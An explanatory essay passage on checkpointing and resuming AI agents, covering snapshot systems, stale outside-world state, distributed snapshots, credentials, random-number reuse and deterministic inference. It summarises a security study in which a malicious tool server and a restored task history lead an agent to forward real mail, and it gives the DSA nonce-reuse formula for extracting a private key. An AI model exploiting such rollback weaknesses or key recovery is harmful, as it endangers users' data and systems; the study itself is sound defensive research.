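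In these cases, each of the two saved parts is correct, but the machine was never in the combined state. Dong and colleagues list other ways a program's memory depends on the disk, including open files, cached Python modules and assumptions about which packages exist. Similarly, the CRIU manual warns that if a program keeps running after its checkpoint, a later restore may fail because the program may have deleted files or changed network connections.

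DeltaBox deals with this by keeping the agent's process idle until it has captured both parts. It makes the checkpoint available to restore only in the last step, so a crash partway through leaves an unused fragment rather than a mismatched pair. Firecracker users manage the disk files themselves and must match each disk to the right memory file.

### What snapshots cost

According to E2B's documentation, a full pause takes about 4 seconds per gigabyte of memory, and a resume takes about 1 second. These delays hardly matter when a sandbox is paused overnight, but they can add up for agents that search for a solution by trying one approach, going back and trying another. Some of these agents may save and restore dozens of times within a task.

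Dong and colleagues measured this on runs from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. Each run averaged about 26 checkpoints and 28 restores. They compared DeltaBox with E2B and CubeSandbox, another system that saves whole virtual machines, and with two simpler methods:

| Method | Average checkpoint | Average restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, then rerun all earlier commands | 313 ms, once per run | 14,221 ms |
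| Copy the files and save processes with CRIU | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

DeltaBox's checkpoints ran while the agent was waiting for the model, so they caused no delay. Restoring from the CRIU image took 9.29 ms on average. This efficiency is possible because little changes between checkpoints. An average step changed 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data.

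The comparison somewhat favours DeltaBox because it saves less than E2B or CubeSandbox. It restores processes inside a virtual machine that keeps running, and it doesn't undo changes the agent made outside the task repository. The first row also matters for the token-record view, because even when rerunning the commands does rebuild the same machine, it takes more than 20 times as long as restoring a snapshot with E2B or CubeSandbox, and thousands of times as long as with DeltaBox.

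### How Crab decides when to save

Another way to reduce the overhead is to take fewer snapshots. Wu, Chang and colleagues found that with 100 sandboxes on one server, saving every sandbox after every turn would require about 17 checkpoints a second. Memory takes far longer to save than files. In their tests, saving 64 processes of 1 GB each at the same time took 47 seconds, whereas a snapshot of the files took at most 22 milliseconds.

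Crab therefore checks what each turn has changed. Small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel record when a program in the sandbox creates, changes, renames or deletes a file. Crab also checks whether any process has started or ended since the last checkpoint, and whether a surviving process has written to its memory. It ignores helper processes that start and finish within the turn.

Depending on the result, Crab saves nothing, only the files, only the processes, or both. If the bus agent reads a log file with `cat`, Crab saves nothing. If the agent installs a package, Crab saves the files, and if it loads `trips`, Crab saves the processes. When only one part has changed, Crab pairs the new copy with the latest copy of the other part.

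Wu, Chang and colleagues report that over 75% of turns needed no checkpoint. Claude Code needed none on 87% of its Terminal-Bench turns, and another agent, iFlow-cli, needed none on about 70%. To check Crab's decisions, the researchers labelled 2,063 iFlow-cli turns by hand. Crab had missed no changes, but it had saved files in 2.3% of the turns that left them unchanged. In tests with one crash per task, runs with Crab took at most 1.9% longer than runs with no crash and no checkpoints. Saving everything after every turn made some runs 3.78 times as long.

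Most turns change only the conversation, but they may still rely on what earlier turns left on the machine, so the token record alone may not be enough to restore the agent. If the bus agent spends ten turns reading log files, Crab can skip ten checkpoints, but the agent still needs the older checkpoint that contains `trips`. In the researchers' crash tests on Terminal-Bench, restoring only the conversation usually led to failure.

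Crab itself relies on the record for part of the state. Some agents, including Claude Code, run inside the sandbox as a process whose memory changes on nearly every turn. Saving that process each time would defeat the purpose of saving selectively, so Crab ignores it when deciding what to save. After a crash, the restored process may be several turns older than the files. Crab then answers the agent's repeated model requests from a log of earlier replies until the agent catches up, without rerunning the old commands.

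### What Inspect leaves out

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, maintains Inspect, a program for running evaluations, some of which last for days. UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing* explains that an Inspect checkpoint contains the main agent's state (such as its messages), files from chosen folders in the sandbox, and Inspect's own data and event history for the run. By default, Inspect saves a checkpoint every 500,000 tokens, and the only sandbox folder it includes is the home folder. It always waits for the end of a turn, so a command that runs for ten minutes delays the next checkpoint until it finishes.

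According to the same page, a checkpoint doesn't cover process memory, running tools or effects outside the sandbox. Background programs and open sockets (endpoints for network connections) are lost on resume, and "the agent is responsible for tolerating this." Inspect also never saves folders named `.cache`, and a package the agent installed outside the chosen folders is lost unless the setup script reinstalls it.

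If the bus agent was working in its home folder, Inspect would restore its messages and the 400 MB file, but not `trips` or the server. Inspect's developers have evidently decided that a long evaluation is worth resuming anyway, which is reasonable if the goal is to recover the task.

### The reply that these are tools and not the agent

A defender of the token-record view can accept all of this and reply, as with Anthropic's lost containers, that a Python session is a tool and an error about `trips` is just another input. On this view, losing the session is like losing a calculator, which makes the work harder but doesn't change the person doing it.

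This reply fits some agents better than others. Wu, Chang and colleagues distinguish agents that run outside the sandbox and send commands to it from agents that run inside it. In the first case, the agent and its tool are on separate computers. In the second, the harness is a process inside the sandbox, so it stops if the sandbox crashes. The model usually runs on a provider's server in either case, so a defender can still correctly claim that the model's state is safe, but this is narrower than the original claim about the agent.

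The calculator comparison also leaves out that the bus agent was storing its work in the session. It chose a sample of 200,000 rows and left it in `trips`, partly because the rows would have taken up far too much of the context. Two runs could have exactly the same tokens so far but different random samples in `trips`. The model would give the same probabilities for its next command in both runs. If it then issued the same command in both, to average the delays by route, the two sessions would print different numbers, and the agent might go on to different conclusions. Someone who wants the resumed run to have the same probabilities over futures therefore has to save the session, whether or not they count it as part of the agent's state.

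The choice of words affects what people may conclude from a resumed run. Suppose a crash interrupts the bus agent during an evaluation and Inspect resumes it without `trips`. If the session was a tool, the evaluators have tested the same agent under worse conditions, but if it was part of the agent, they have tested an agent that lost some of its working memory halfway through. In either case, the score isn't directly comparable with one from an uninterrupted run.

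## The view that no snapshot is complete, because the world outside does not stop

Suppose a company asks an agent to buy forty laptops. By Friday evening the agent has compared prices, logged in to a supplier's website, obtained a manager's approval for one model and emailed the supplier a question about delivery. The operator saves everything on the agent's machine, shuts it down and resumes it on Monday morning. The files, memory and running programs all come back. But over the weekend the price may have risen, the login may have expired, the manager may have withdrawn the approval, and the supplier may have replied.

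The third view is that an agent that depends on the outside world has no complete snapshot. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, uses the term "outside world" for whatever can't be rolled back with the system. A printer can't unprint a character, and a cash machine can't recover the money it has given to a customer. A better snapshot of the machine wouldn't help, because the outside world isn't part of the machine.

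### What a consistent snapshot requires

The problem is much older than AI agents. In *Distributed Snapshots*, Chandy and Lamport (1985) asked how computers that share no clock and communicate only by messages could record their joint state while they keep working. They compared the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds. The scene is too large for one photograph, so several photographers have to take pictures while the birds keep flying and then piece the pictures together.

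In the paper's simplest example, two computers, $p$ and $q$, pass a single baton back and forth. (The paper calls the baton a token, but it is unrelated to a language model's tokens.) If someone records $p$ while it holds the baton, then records the connection to $q$ just after $p$ sends it, the record contains two batons. If someone records the connection before $p$ sends the baton and records $p$ afterward, the record contains none.

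Chandy and Lamport's solution uses a special message called a marker:

1. One computer records its own state. It then sends a marker on each outgoing connection before it sends anything else.
2. When another computer receives its first marker, it immediately records its own state, records the connection the marker came through as empty, and sends markers on its own outgoing connections.
3. On each of its other incoming connections, it records the messages that arrive before the marker does. These messages were in transit.
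4. Once every computer has received a marker on every incoming connection, the recorded pieces make up the snapshot.

The method assumes that messages arrive in the order they were sent. Anything $p$ sends after recording its state therefore reaches $q$ after the marker, by which time $q$ has already recorded its own state. So the snapshot can't show a message as received by $q$ but not yet sent by $p$.

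The joint state in the snapshot may never have existed at any one moment. But Chandy and Lamport proved that the system could have passed through it on the way from its state when the recording began to its state when the recording ended. This is because two neighbouring events on different computers can swap order without changing the result, unless the second is the receipt of a message sent in the first. Elnozahy and colleagues accept the same standard for recovery after a crash, requiring only that the restored state could have occurred in a run without failures.

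However, the method works only if every party takes part, because a computer can record only its own state and the messages it sends and receives. To take a consistent snapshot of the laptop purchase, the supplier and the company's bank would have to respond to the agent's markers and record their own states. To restore that snapshot on Monday, they would also have to return to their Friday states, which would undo other customers' orders and payments. No bank will do this for one customer's agent, and an ordinary website has no way to take part.

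### A model of a resumed agent

In their security study of rollback, Wu and colleagues adapt this way of describing a system to agents. They divide the agent's system into parts, such as the main agent, the conversation history, the files and a running tool. A checkpoint covers a set $K$ of these parts. If the operator restores it at time $t_r$, the agent resumes from the combination

$$\bigl(S_K,\; R,\; W^{t_r}\bigr),$$

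where $S_K$ stands for the saved states of the parts in $K$, $R$ for whatever states the other parts happen to be in, and $W^{t_r}$ for the outside world at the time of the restore. Even if $K$ contains every part of the agent's system, $W$ always comes from the present.

The pieces can therefore come from three different times. Suppose the harness saved the laptop agent's messages at 15:00, before the agent had chosen a model. At 16:00 the agent wrote its choice in a spreadsheet, at 16:30 the supplier raised the price, and at 17:00 the harness crashed. If the operator restores only the messages, the agent resumes with a combination that never existed in the original run: a conversation from before the choice, a spreadsheet that contains the choice, and a new price that appears in neither.

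Wu and colleagues identify five kinds of failure:

- Incomplete internal state coverage: the checkpoint leaves out a part of the agent's system that the resumed run needs.
- Inconsistent checkpoint state: the saved parts come from moments that don't fit together, like the bus agent's row count and its results file.
- External state mismatch: the restored state relies on something about the outside world that is no longer true.
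- Unbound nondeterministic replay: the agent repeats a step and gets a different result, but an approval or check based on the first result still counts.
- Unrecorded external effects: the agent did something in the outside world after the checkpoint, and the restored state has no record of it.

A full snapshot of the machine can prevent the first two, and E2B's snapshots did so in the study's tests, though external mismatches still occurred. To define a mismatch, Wu and colleagues use a function $\Gamma(s, W)$, which equals 1 if the judgements and assumptions in state $s$ are valid in world $W$, and 0 if they aren't. With $t_c$ for the time of the checkpoint, a mismatch means that

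$$\Gamma(s, W^{t_c}) = 1 \quad \text{but} \quad \Gamma(s, W^{t_r}) = 0.$$

If the laptop agent's notes give a price of €900, within the approved budget, and the price has risen to €1,050 by Monday, the notes are wrong even though they are an exact copy of Friday's. Wu and colleagues found no system that generally rechecks such assumptions when it restores a checkpoint.

### Connections and messages in transit

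Each end of a network connection keeps its own count of what it has sent and received. A snapshot can save the agent's end, but the supplier's server will probably have closed its own long before Monday. Firecracker's documentation doesn't guarantee that connections survive a restore. An operator can't keep a connection open without the other end, but can usually open a new one. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, also uses Firecracker, and its *Best practices for Lambda MicroVMs* recommends that customers check all connections and cached data whenever a machine resumes.

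A new connection, or even one that survived, doesn't necessarily restore the state the other party was keeping. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this with Cline and a test mail service that applied each forwarding rule to whichever mailbox was active. The agent saved a checkpoint just before adding a rule to a disposable mailbox. It added the rule, then switched to a real mailbox for a read-only check. A malicious tool server made that check fail, and the user restored the earlier task history. Following that history, the agent repeated the forwarding command, but the real mailbox was still active, so the service forwarded real mail. An agent in this position has to select the mailbox again or query the service to find out which one is active.

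Chandy and Lamport's method would also save messages in transit, since the receiving computer records them. Firecracker snapshots don't include network traffic that has left the virtual machine or hasn't yet entered it, and Wu and colleagues leave such messages out of their model except where a framework has stored them. The supplier's email is safe because it stays on a mail server until the agent fetches it. A notification sent straight to the stopped machine may be lost unless the sender resends it. An operator can avoid some of these losses by keeping a separate program running to receive the agent's messages and store them until the agent returns. Elnozahy and colleagues describe a similar precaution of saving each input before the application processes it, because the outside world may not be able to produce it again.

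### Clocks and the word "now"

When Firecracker restores a machine, the machine's clock continues from the time it stopped, so something has to set it forward. In 2025 a customer of the hosting company Fly.io reported in *VMs booting with outdated system time after suspension* that resumed machines handled their first few requests with the old time before the clock corrected itself. If the laptop agent's machine still had Friday's time on Monday, a program that checks expiry dates could accept a quotation that expired on Sunday.

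Correcting the machine's clock doesn't add the new date to the model's context. In the formula $x_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid h_t)$, $t$ counts tokens, not hours, so the model gives the same probabilities on Monday as on Friday until new tokens include the date. If the agent wrote on Friday that "the supplier has 60 in stock now", its context will still contain that sentence on Monday.

Wu and colleagues counted expressions like this in 1,735 agent runs and found 1,357 references whose meaning depended on circumstances outside the checkpoint, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state". These references could mislead a restored agent, but the count does not measure actual mistakes, and many were probably harmless. The researchers recommend recording a specific time, version or object instead. For example, "60 in stock at 16:10 on Friday" will still be true on Monday, though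 the agent has to check the stock again before ordering.

### Credentials and permissions

A snapshot can contain a complete password or login token, but whoever issued the credential decides whether it still works. If the laptop agent's login expired on Saturday, the agent can log in again as long as it or the operator still has permission. If the company removed the agent's access on Saturday, restoring Friday's token shouldn't bring that access back.

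*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a system for running agents with controlled permissions, handles permissions separately from the rest of the restored state. A new agent started from a checkpoint gets only the saved permissions that the original agent still holds, subject to any limits on the task, so permissions withdrawn since the checkpoint stay withdrawn. The system also rechecks permissions when the agent acts.

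The restored state is meant to differ from the saved one, because an exact restoration would bring back the agent's old permissions, which the company was trying to prevent.

### Facts that other people can change

The operator can save a copy of a price list, a contract or a code repository, but the copy doesn't show whether the original has since changed. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a list of current employees and uses it to send confidential documents. If someone on the list leaves before the agent resumes, that person may still receive them.

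Even the agent's tools can change. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) studied how the remote servers that provide tools to agents change, and criticised many benchmarks for testing agents in environments that stay the same. If the supplier changes its ordering tool over the weekend, the saved tool definition may describe a command that no longer works.

Checking everything again would be slow and often unnecessary. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025), reviewers judge whether an assistant should answer from information it already has or look it up again. Their instructions are to consider how much time has passed and how quickly the information changes. A stock price may need refreshing every few seconds or minutes, while a list of UN members might stay accurate for a year.

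To see how much a pause matters, suppose that changes to a fact arrive at random at an average rate $\lambda$. The probability that it has changed after a time $\tau$ is then

$$1 - e^{-\lambda\tau}.$$

If the laptop price changes once a day on average, there is about a 0.03% chance that it changes in the 30 seconds between checking it and placing an order. Over the 64 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning, the chance is about 93%. For a fact that changes once in ten years, the chance over the same weekend is about 0.07%. Real prices don't change so regularly, but the comparison explains why an agent might recheck the price but not the supplier's country.

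### When an exact copy causes the fault

A snapshot can cause problems through what it restores as well as what it leaves out. In *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, Ristenpart and Yilek (2010) found security faults that occur because restoring a virtual machine exactly can make it reuse random numbers that it should use only once.

At the time, browsers usually opened a secure connection by choosing a secret number and sending it, encrypted, to the server. The browser and the server then derived their encryption keys from it. Ristenpart and Yilek took a snapshot of a virtual machine with a browser open, restored it and visited one server, then restored it again and visited another. Firefox sent both servers the same secret in all three trials, on Windows and on Linux. The owner of the first server could then work out the keys for the browser's connection to the second. Chrome on Linux had the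 same fault if it had visited a secure site before the snapshot, while the other browsers they tested on Windows never sent both servers the same secret. Moving the mouse by 100 pixels was enough to prevent the fault in Firefox, which mixed mouse movements into its random numbers.

The consequences for a server could be worse. In DSA, a method of signing messages, the server has a private key $x$ and picks a new random number $n$ for each message $m$. The signature consists of a number $a$, which depends on $n$ and some public values, and a number

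$$b = n^{-1}\bigl(H(m) + xa\bigr) \bmod q,$$

where $H(m)$ is a short digest of the message and $q$ is a public prime. If the server runs twice from one snapshot and signs two different messages with the same $n$, then $a$ is also the same. Anyone with the two messages and signatures can calculate

$$n = \frac{H(m_1) - H(m_2)}{b_1 - b_2}, \qquad x = \frac{n\,b_1 - H(m_1)}{a} \pmod q,$$

and use the private key to impersonate the server. Ristenpart and Yilek showed that an attacker could extract a key from the Apache web server this way.

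In these cases the snapshot contained the complete state of the machine, but it could not include the fact that another run later used the number. So these faults also support the third view.

According to Firecracker's documentation, it is safe to stop a machine after its snapshot and resume it once, as with the laptop agent's weekend. It becomes unsafe when the original keeps running or several machines start from the same snapshot, which can easily happen to an agent that tries several approaches from one saved point. Programs use random numbers as identifiers as well as secrets. Brooker (2022), an engineer at AWS, quotes *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) on how widely systems use random identifiers for database entries and requests. Two copies of the laptop agent might give different orders the same number.

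The usual remedy is to change part of the state after restoring it. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies a 128-bit identifier that changes whenever someone clones a virtual machine or restores it to an earlier state, so that programs can detect the change and get new random numbers. Linux uses the identifier for its central random-number generator, but Chalios (2022), in *#snapsafe*, pointed out that other generators and identifiers stayed the same after cloning. AWS's *Working with snapshots* still advises customers to create identifiers and secrets only after a machine has started, and to use a modified version of the encryption library OpenSSL.

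Exact continuation, by contrast, requires the operator to restore the position of the sampler's random-number generator. The operator can meet both requirements if the sampler has its own generator, by restoring that generator and giving new random numbers to the programs that produce secrets and identifiers.

### What an interruption adds

The world also changes while an agent is running. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examined agents that check something with one tool call and rely on the result in the next, although what they checked may have changed in between. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, the study used 66 tasks, and its combined defences reduced the share of runs with this flaw from 12% to 8%. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examined a shorter gap, in which a web page changes after an agent has chosen a button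 but before it clicks. The survey reports that this problem was common across ten browser agents.

An agent can therefore hold outdated beliefs even if it was never interrupted. If the laptop agent had kept running all weekend while it waited for the manager's approval, its Friday price would have been just as old on Monday. An interruption makes outdated beliefs more likely because it lengthens the delay. It can also cause the agent to lose a login or connection that it would have kept active while running.

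A stopped agent may also miss events. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) found that current models can, without special training, react to new information while working on something else. An agent set up this way could have read the supplier's reply on Saturday and reserved the last forty laptops. An agent that only reads messages between turns would have missed less by being stopped.

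An agent that keeps running doesn't necessarily handle events well. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark in which the environment changes regardless of what the agent does, because earlier tests usually left this out. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents that kept working while subagents (helper agents) did parts of the task. All nine completed fewer tasks when the subagents' results arrived separately during the work than when they arrived in batches. A resumed agent that gets a weekend's messages together might even handle them more easily than one that gets them as they arrive, though the benchmark didn't test resumption.

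The third view has a stronger case against returning an agent to an earlier checkpoint than against pausing it. After a pause, the laptop agent is mostly in a situation that a very slow agent could have reached without stopping, so it comes close to meeting the standard of Elnozahy and colleagues. But if the agent places the order and the operator then restores a checkpoint from before it, the supplier has an order that the agent's state does not contain. No uninterrupted run could have produced this combination, and it may lead the agent to order again.

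The view is also too strong if it means no agent can have a complete snapshot. In *Business Arena*, for example, the marketplace is a simulation, so the testers can restore it along with the agent. The view applies when an agent depends on things its operator can't restore.

The laptop agent's operator can at least add a message on Monday giving the date and saying that the agent has been stopped since Friday. The agent is then more likely to check the price, the login and its email before ordering. The message also changes the token record, so the operator gives up exact continuation for a better chance of task recovery.

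## Whether a resumed agent must take the same path: sampling and rounding

If an operator stops the date-repair agent, saves its tokens and everything on its machine, and resumes it with the same weights before anything outside has changed, the agent may still act differently than it would have without the interruption. The sampler may draw different random numbers, or the server may round its arithmetic differently, which slightly changes the token probabilities. If this changes a token, that token becomes part of the history, and every later token depends on it.

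### Saving the sampler's random numbers

Samplers usually get their random numbers from a formula. One common kind of generator takes a seed $s$, which stays the same throughout the run, and a counter $t$, which goes up by one at each draw, and scrambles them into a number between 0 and 1:

$$u_t = f(s, t).$$

The results look random, but the same seed and counter always give the same number. A simple sampler lays the tokens' probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and picks the token whose stretch contains $u_t$. If the date-repair agent has a 0.6 probability of opening the parser and a 0.4 probability of opening the test file, a draw of 0.35 picks the parser and 0.83 picks the test file.

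A checkpoint that includes the seed and the counter therefore lets the resumed agent reproduce every future draw, and takes only a few extra bytes. If the counter is the token's position in the sequence, the token record already contains it, so the operator only has to add the seed.

Saving the seed without the counter can be worse than saving neither. If the counter goes back to zero, the resumed run reuses the random draws from the start of the job. Suppose the agent made five choices before the stop, each using one draw to pick between two options with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and faces five more such choices after it resumes. The second five would copy the first five. They would be determined by the earlier choices instead of having odds of 0.6 and 0.4, so even same-distribution continuation would fail.

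On a shared server, a request's draws can also depend on which other requests the server is handling. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a remedy in SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. The sampler computes random noise $g_i$ for each token $i$ from a seeded hash function, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the largest total:

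$$x = \arg\max_i\,(\ln p_i + g_i), \qquad g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i).$$

Noise of this form (called Gumbel noise) makes the sampler pick each token with exactly the probability $p_i$, and the same inputs and seed always give the same token.

Many operators can't set a sampling seed. In *RippleCP*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) measured how much checkpoints help a coding agent. The Codex program they used didn't let them control the seed, so they had to repeat their trials to average out the randomness.

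### Ten choices

Suppose the date-repair agent has ten choices left, each between two options with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Two independent runs make the same choice if both take the likelier option or both take the other one, so at each step they match with probability

$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52.$$

The two runs match at all ten steps with probability $0.52^{10} \approx 0.0014$, or about once in 700 attempts. Their distributions are still identical, because each of the 1,024 possible paths has the same probability in both runs.

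The same calculation applies to two uninterrupted runs. So if a resumed agent with fresh random numbers takes a different path, that isn't evidence that its checkpoint was missing something.

An operator could remove the sampler's randomness by always picking the most probable token, a setting called temperature 0, but this can make an agent worse. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs on 500 software tasks, using three models, two agent programs and two temperature settings. With one of the agent programs, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. Another model, Devstral-2, did about equally well at both. Temperature 0 didn't make the runs repeatable either, because servers also differ in how they round.

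### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most of a model's numbers to a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 123, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 123 and 0.4 first, it gets 123.4, which it rounds to 123, and adding the other 0.4 gives 123 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 123 gives 123.8, which it rounds to 124. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

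Horace He argued that the unpredictable order in which a graphics processor's many cores finish mostly does not explain why a language model's outputs vary. That common explanation depends on the processor adding the cores' results as they arrive, but the programs that compute a forward pass hardly ever add numbers that way. When he multiplied the same two large matrices a thousand times, every result was identical to the last bit.

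The order changes because servers process several customers' requests together, in a batch. Each number in a layer is a sum of many products. With a large batch there are plenty of sums to go round, and each core can do a whole one. With a small batch some cores would have nothing to do, so the server may split each sum among several cores and then add up their subtotals. For four products, the server might compute

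$$((a_1 + a_2) + a_3) + a_4 \quad\text{or}\quad (a_1 + a_2) + (a_3 + a_4),$$

which can round differently. From the customer's side, the same request gives different results depending on how busy the server is.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tested this on ordinary serving software. Repeated runs gave identical bits as long as the processor type, software versions, number format, batch size and the way the model was spread over processors all stayed the same. The text of the other requests in the batch never made a difference. The exceptions were some models with weights rounded to integers, where one piece of software added results in the order they arrived.

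Cankaya proposes that servers record the batch size, one whole number per forward pass, so that auditors can reproduce past outputs exactly. An operator couldn't use this record to work out what a stopped agent would have done next, because the agent's later batch sizes would have depended on how many other customers were sending requests at the time. So on an ordinary server, a checkpoint can't contain everything needed to continue exactly, even if it includes the seed.

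### Rebuilding the cache in one pass

When an agent resumes from saved tokens, the server usually rebuilds the key-value cache by processing many tokens at once, whereas the original run processed most of the model's output one token at a time. Both methods use the same equations, but the server may group the additions differently.

He gives an example in which attention processes keys and values in blocks of 32. If 80 are already in the cache and the server handles 48 new ones separately, it needs three blocks for the cached ones and two for the new. If it processes all 128 together, it needs only four blocks, so the subtotals differ.

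Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested almost exactly what happens when an agent resumes. They had one server generate a response token by token and a separate server process the same tokens from scratch. At 384 positions for each model, they compared the two servers' scores for every possible next token and counted a match only if every bit agreed. FA3 and Triton in the table are two versions of the attention software.

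| Serving software and mode | Matches out of 384, Llama-3.1-8B | Matches out of 384, Gemma 3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 53 | 5 |
| SGLang, default | 59 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 384 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 384 | 192 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 384 | 5 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 3 | 3 |
| Vosti | 384 | 384 |

With default settings, a rebuilt state usually differs from the original in at least some bits. The counts don't measure how large the differences are, and Qin and colleagues point out that a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug. But a mode can make results independent of the batch and still fail to reproduce a cache after a restart. For example, SGLang's deterministic mode with Triton matched in all of the Llama tests that varied only the batch, but in almost none of the tests in this table.

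Vosti, the researchers' own server, always uses the same sequence of operations for a given position. The researchers also wrote a computer-checked proof that every entry in its cache equals the value Vosti would get by recomputing it from the tokens. The proof assumes, among other things, that the compiler and hardware work as expected.

### One thousand answers about Richard Feynman

To see how much rounding can change a model's text, Horace He asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The temperature was 0, so the sampler added no randomness, and each answer was 1,000 tokens long.

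The model's 1,000 answers included 80 distinct versions, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's birth date, 11 May 1918. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The remaining differences arose later in the answers.

At temperature 0, the sampler always picks the token with the highest score, so when two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding error can change which one it picks. With ordinary sampling, the same error would only slightly change the odds of picking each token.

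He then replaced the relevant kernels (the small programs that carry out each operation on the processor) with batch-invariant ones, which add the numbers for a request in the same order whatever the batch size. For attention, this meant fixing the number of keys in each piece instead of the number of pieces. A normal kernel might split 1,000 keys into four pieces of 250. The batch-invariant version splits them into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

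Making the server deterministic slowed it down. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds with the usual settings, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds with a deterministic version that used an improved attention kernel.

### Deterministic serving in 2026

The two best-known open programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer this as an option. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as a beta. It runs on many recent processors from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. Its developers have tested it on a list of models that includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3, which may partly explain the Gemma results in the table. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar option that works with three versions of the attention software. Each request can have its own sampling seed, which defaults to 42.

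How much deterministic mode slows a server depends heavily on the model and on how busy the server is. In September 2025 LMSYS reported an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, using a small model on one processor. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) tested larger models on four processors at a range of loads. SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per token as its standard mode, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long. Some of the worst results came from servers whose queues were steadily growing.

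*LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needs deterministic results can force every other request in the batch onto the slower kernels. In one test, this cut the server's output by 56%.

Researchers have found several ways to reduce the slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) describes a system that keeps the ordinary fast kernels and pads each batch to a standard shape, so that the kernels add in the same order. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its developers built batch-invariant kernels into both training and serving, with minimal overhead. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels already give the same results for any batch, and that results differ because the server switches between kernels. Their system, Detent, fixes the choice of kernels in advance for each kind of workload. It took 1.01 to 1.22 times as long per token as the standard mode.

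An operator who controls the server can therefore make the model and sampler continue exactly as they would have without the interruption, with modest overhead. However, Detent's outputs match only for the same model, hardware setup and settings, so the path may change if the operator resumes the agent on a different type of processor.

### Whether the lost bits are part of the agent's state

The programmer Armin Ronacher argues in *LLM APIs are a Synchronization Problem* that a model has an internal working state that its tokens don't capture. He says an operator can replay the tokens and get the text back, but not "the exact derived state the model had built".

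This is true of the bits on an ordinary server, as the first two rows of the table show, but not of the function the server computes. The original cache and the rebuilt one are both rounded versions of the same quantities, which the weights and the tokens determine. There is no more reason to treat the original as correct, since its last digits would have been different if the server had been busier.

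The lost bits contain none of the agent's progress, because the information they add to the tokens is about the server and not the agent's work. Cankaya suggests using rounding errors as a fingerprint of the hardware and software that produced an output. A server that always adds in the same order, such as Vosti, restores these bits too.

Ronacher's objection is stronger if the operator changes the software between the stop and the restart. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared four serving programs on the same school-level maths problems. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B varied by only 0.22 percentage points between programs, but that of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model varied by 4.55 points. Changing the program evidently changes how often some models succeed, so an operator should save the software version along with the tokens.

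### Whether a different path loses anything

If the probabilities are the same, it's hard to say what the agent has lost by taking another path. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines $V(h_t)$ as the probability that an agent succeeds if it continues from the history $h_t$ with the steps it has left. Everything the agent has worked out so far affects $V$, but that doesn't include the random numbers it hasn't drawn yet.

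Suppose an operator interrupts 100 runs, each with $V = 0.6$, and resumes them with fresh random numbers. Without the interruption, about 60 would have succeeded. With it, about 36 of those 60 still succeed and 24 fail, while about 24 of the other 40 now succeed. The total is still about 60, but the outcome changes in about 48 runs.

The opposing argument is that an operator usually has one run, not 100, and that run may have been about to succeed. If the random number generator's seed was already set, the run's next steps may even have been determined. Knowing that someone else's failing run might have been rescued is little comfort to an operator with a single important job.

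"About to succeed" can mean two things. If the date-repair agent has already noticed that the parser treats every February as having 28 days, that discovery is in its tokens and $V$ is high, so a resumed agent will probably finish too. If the agent would have noticed it only because of a lucky draw two steps later, it had discovered nothing when it was stopped. Fresh draws are just as likely to be lucky, and nobody could have known that the old ones were better without running them.

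Exact continuation can be harmful. Suppose an agent crashes because it issues a command that uses up all the memory, and the operator restores a checkpoint from just before. With the same seed and the same arithmetic, the agent issues the same command and crashes again, but with fresh random numbers it may do something else. Exact repetition is more useful for debugging, audits and some kinds of training, where people need to reproduce what a model did.

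### How far small differences can grow

Tiny differences can lead to different outcomes. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the same task typically split within the first 1% of their tokens, even at temperature 0. In one case, a Qwen model had to add a method to part of the Django web framework. Two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "search for the Paginator class" and the other with "check the Django source code". The first run looked in a single file and put the new method in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task. Neither run had used a tool before they split, so the difference must have come from the server.

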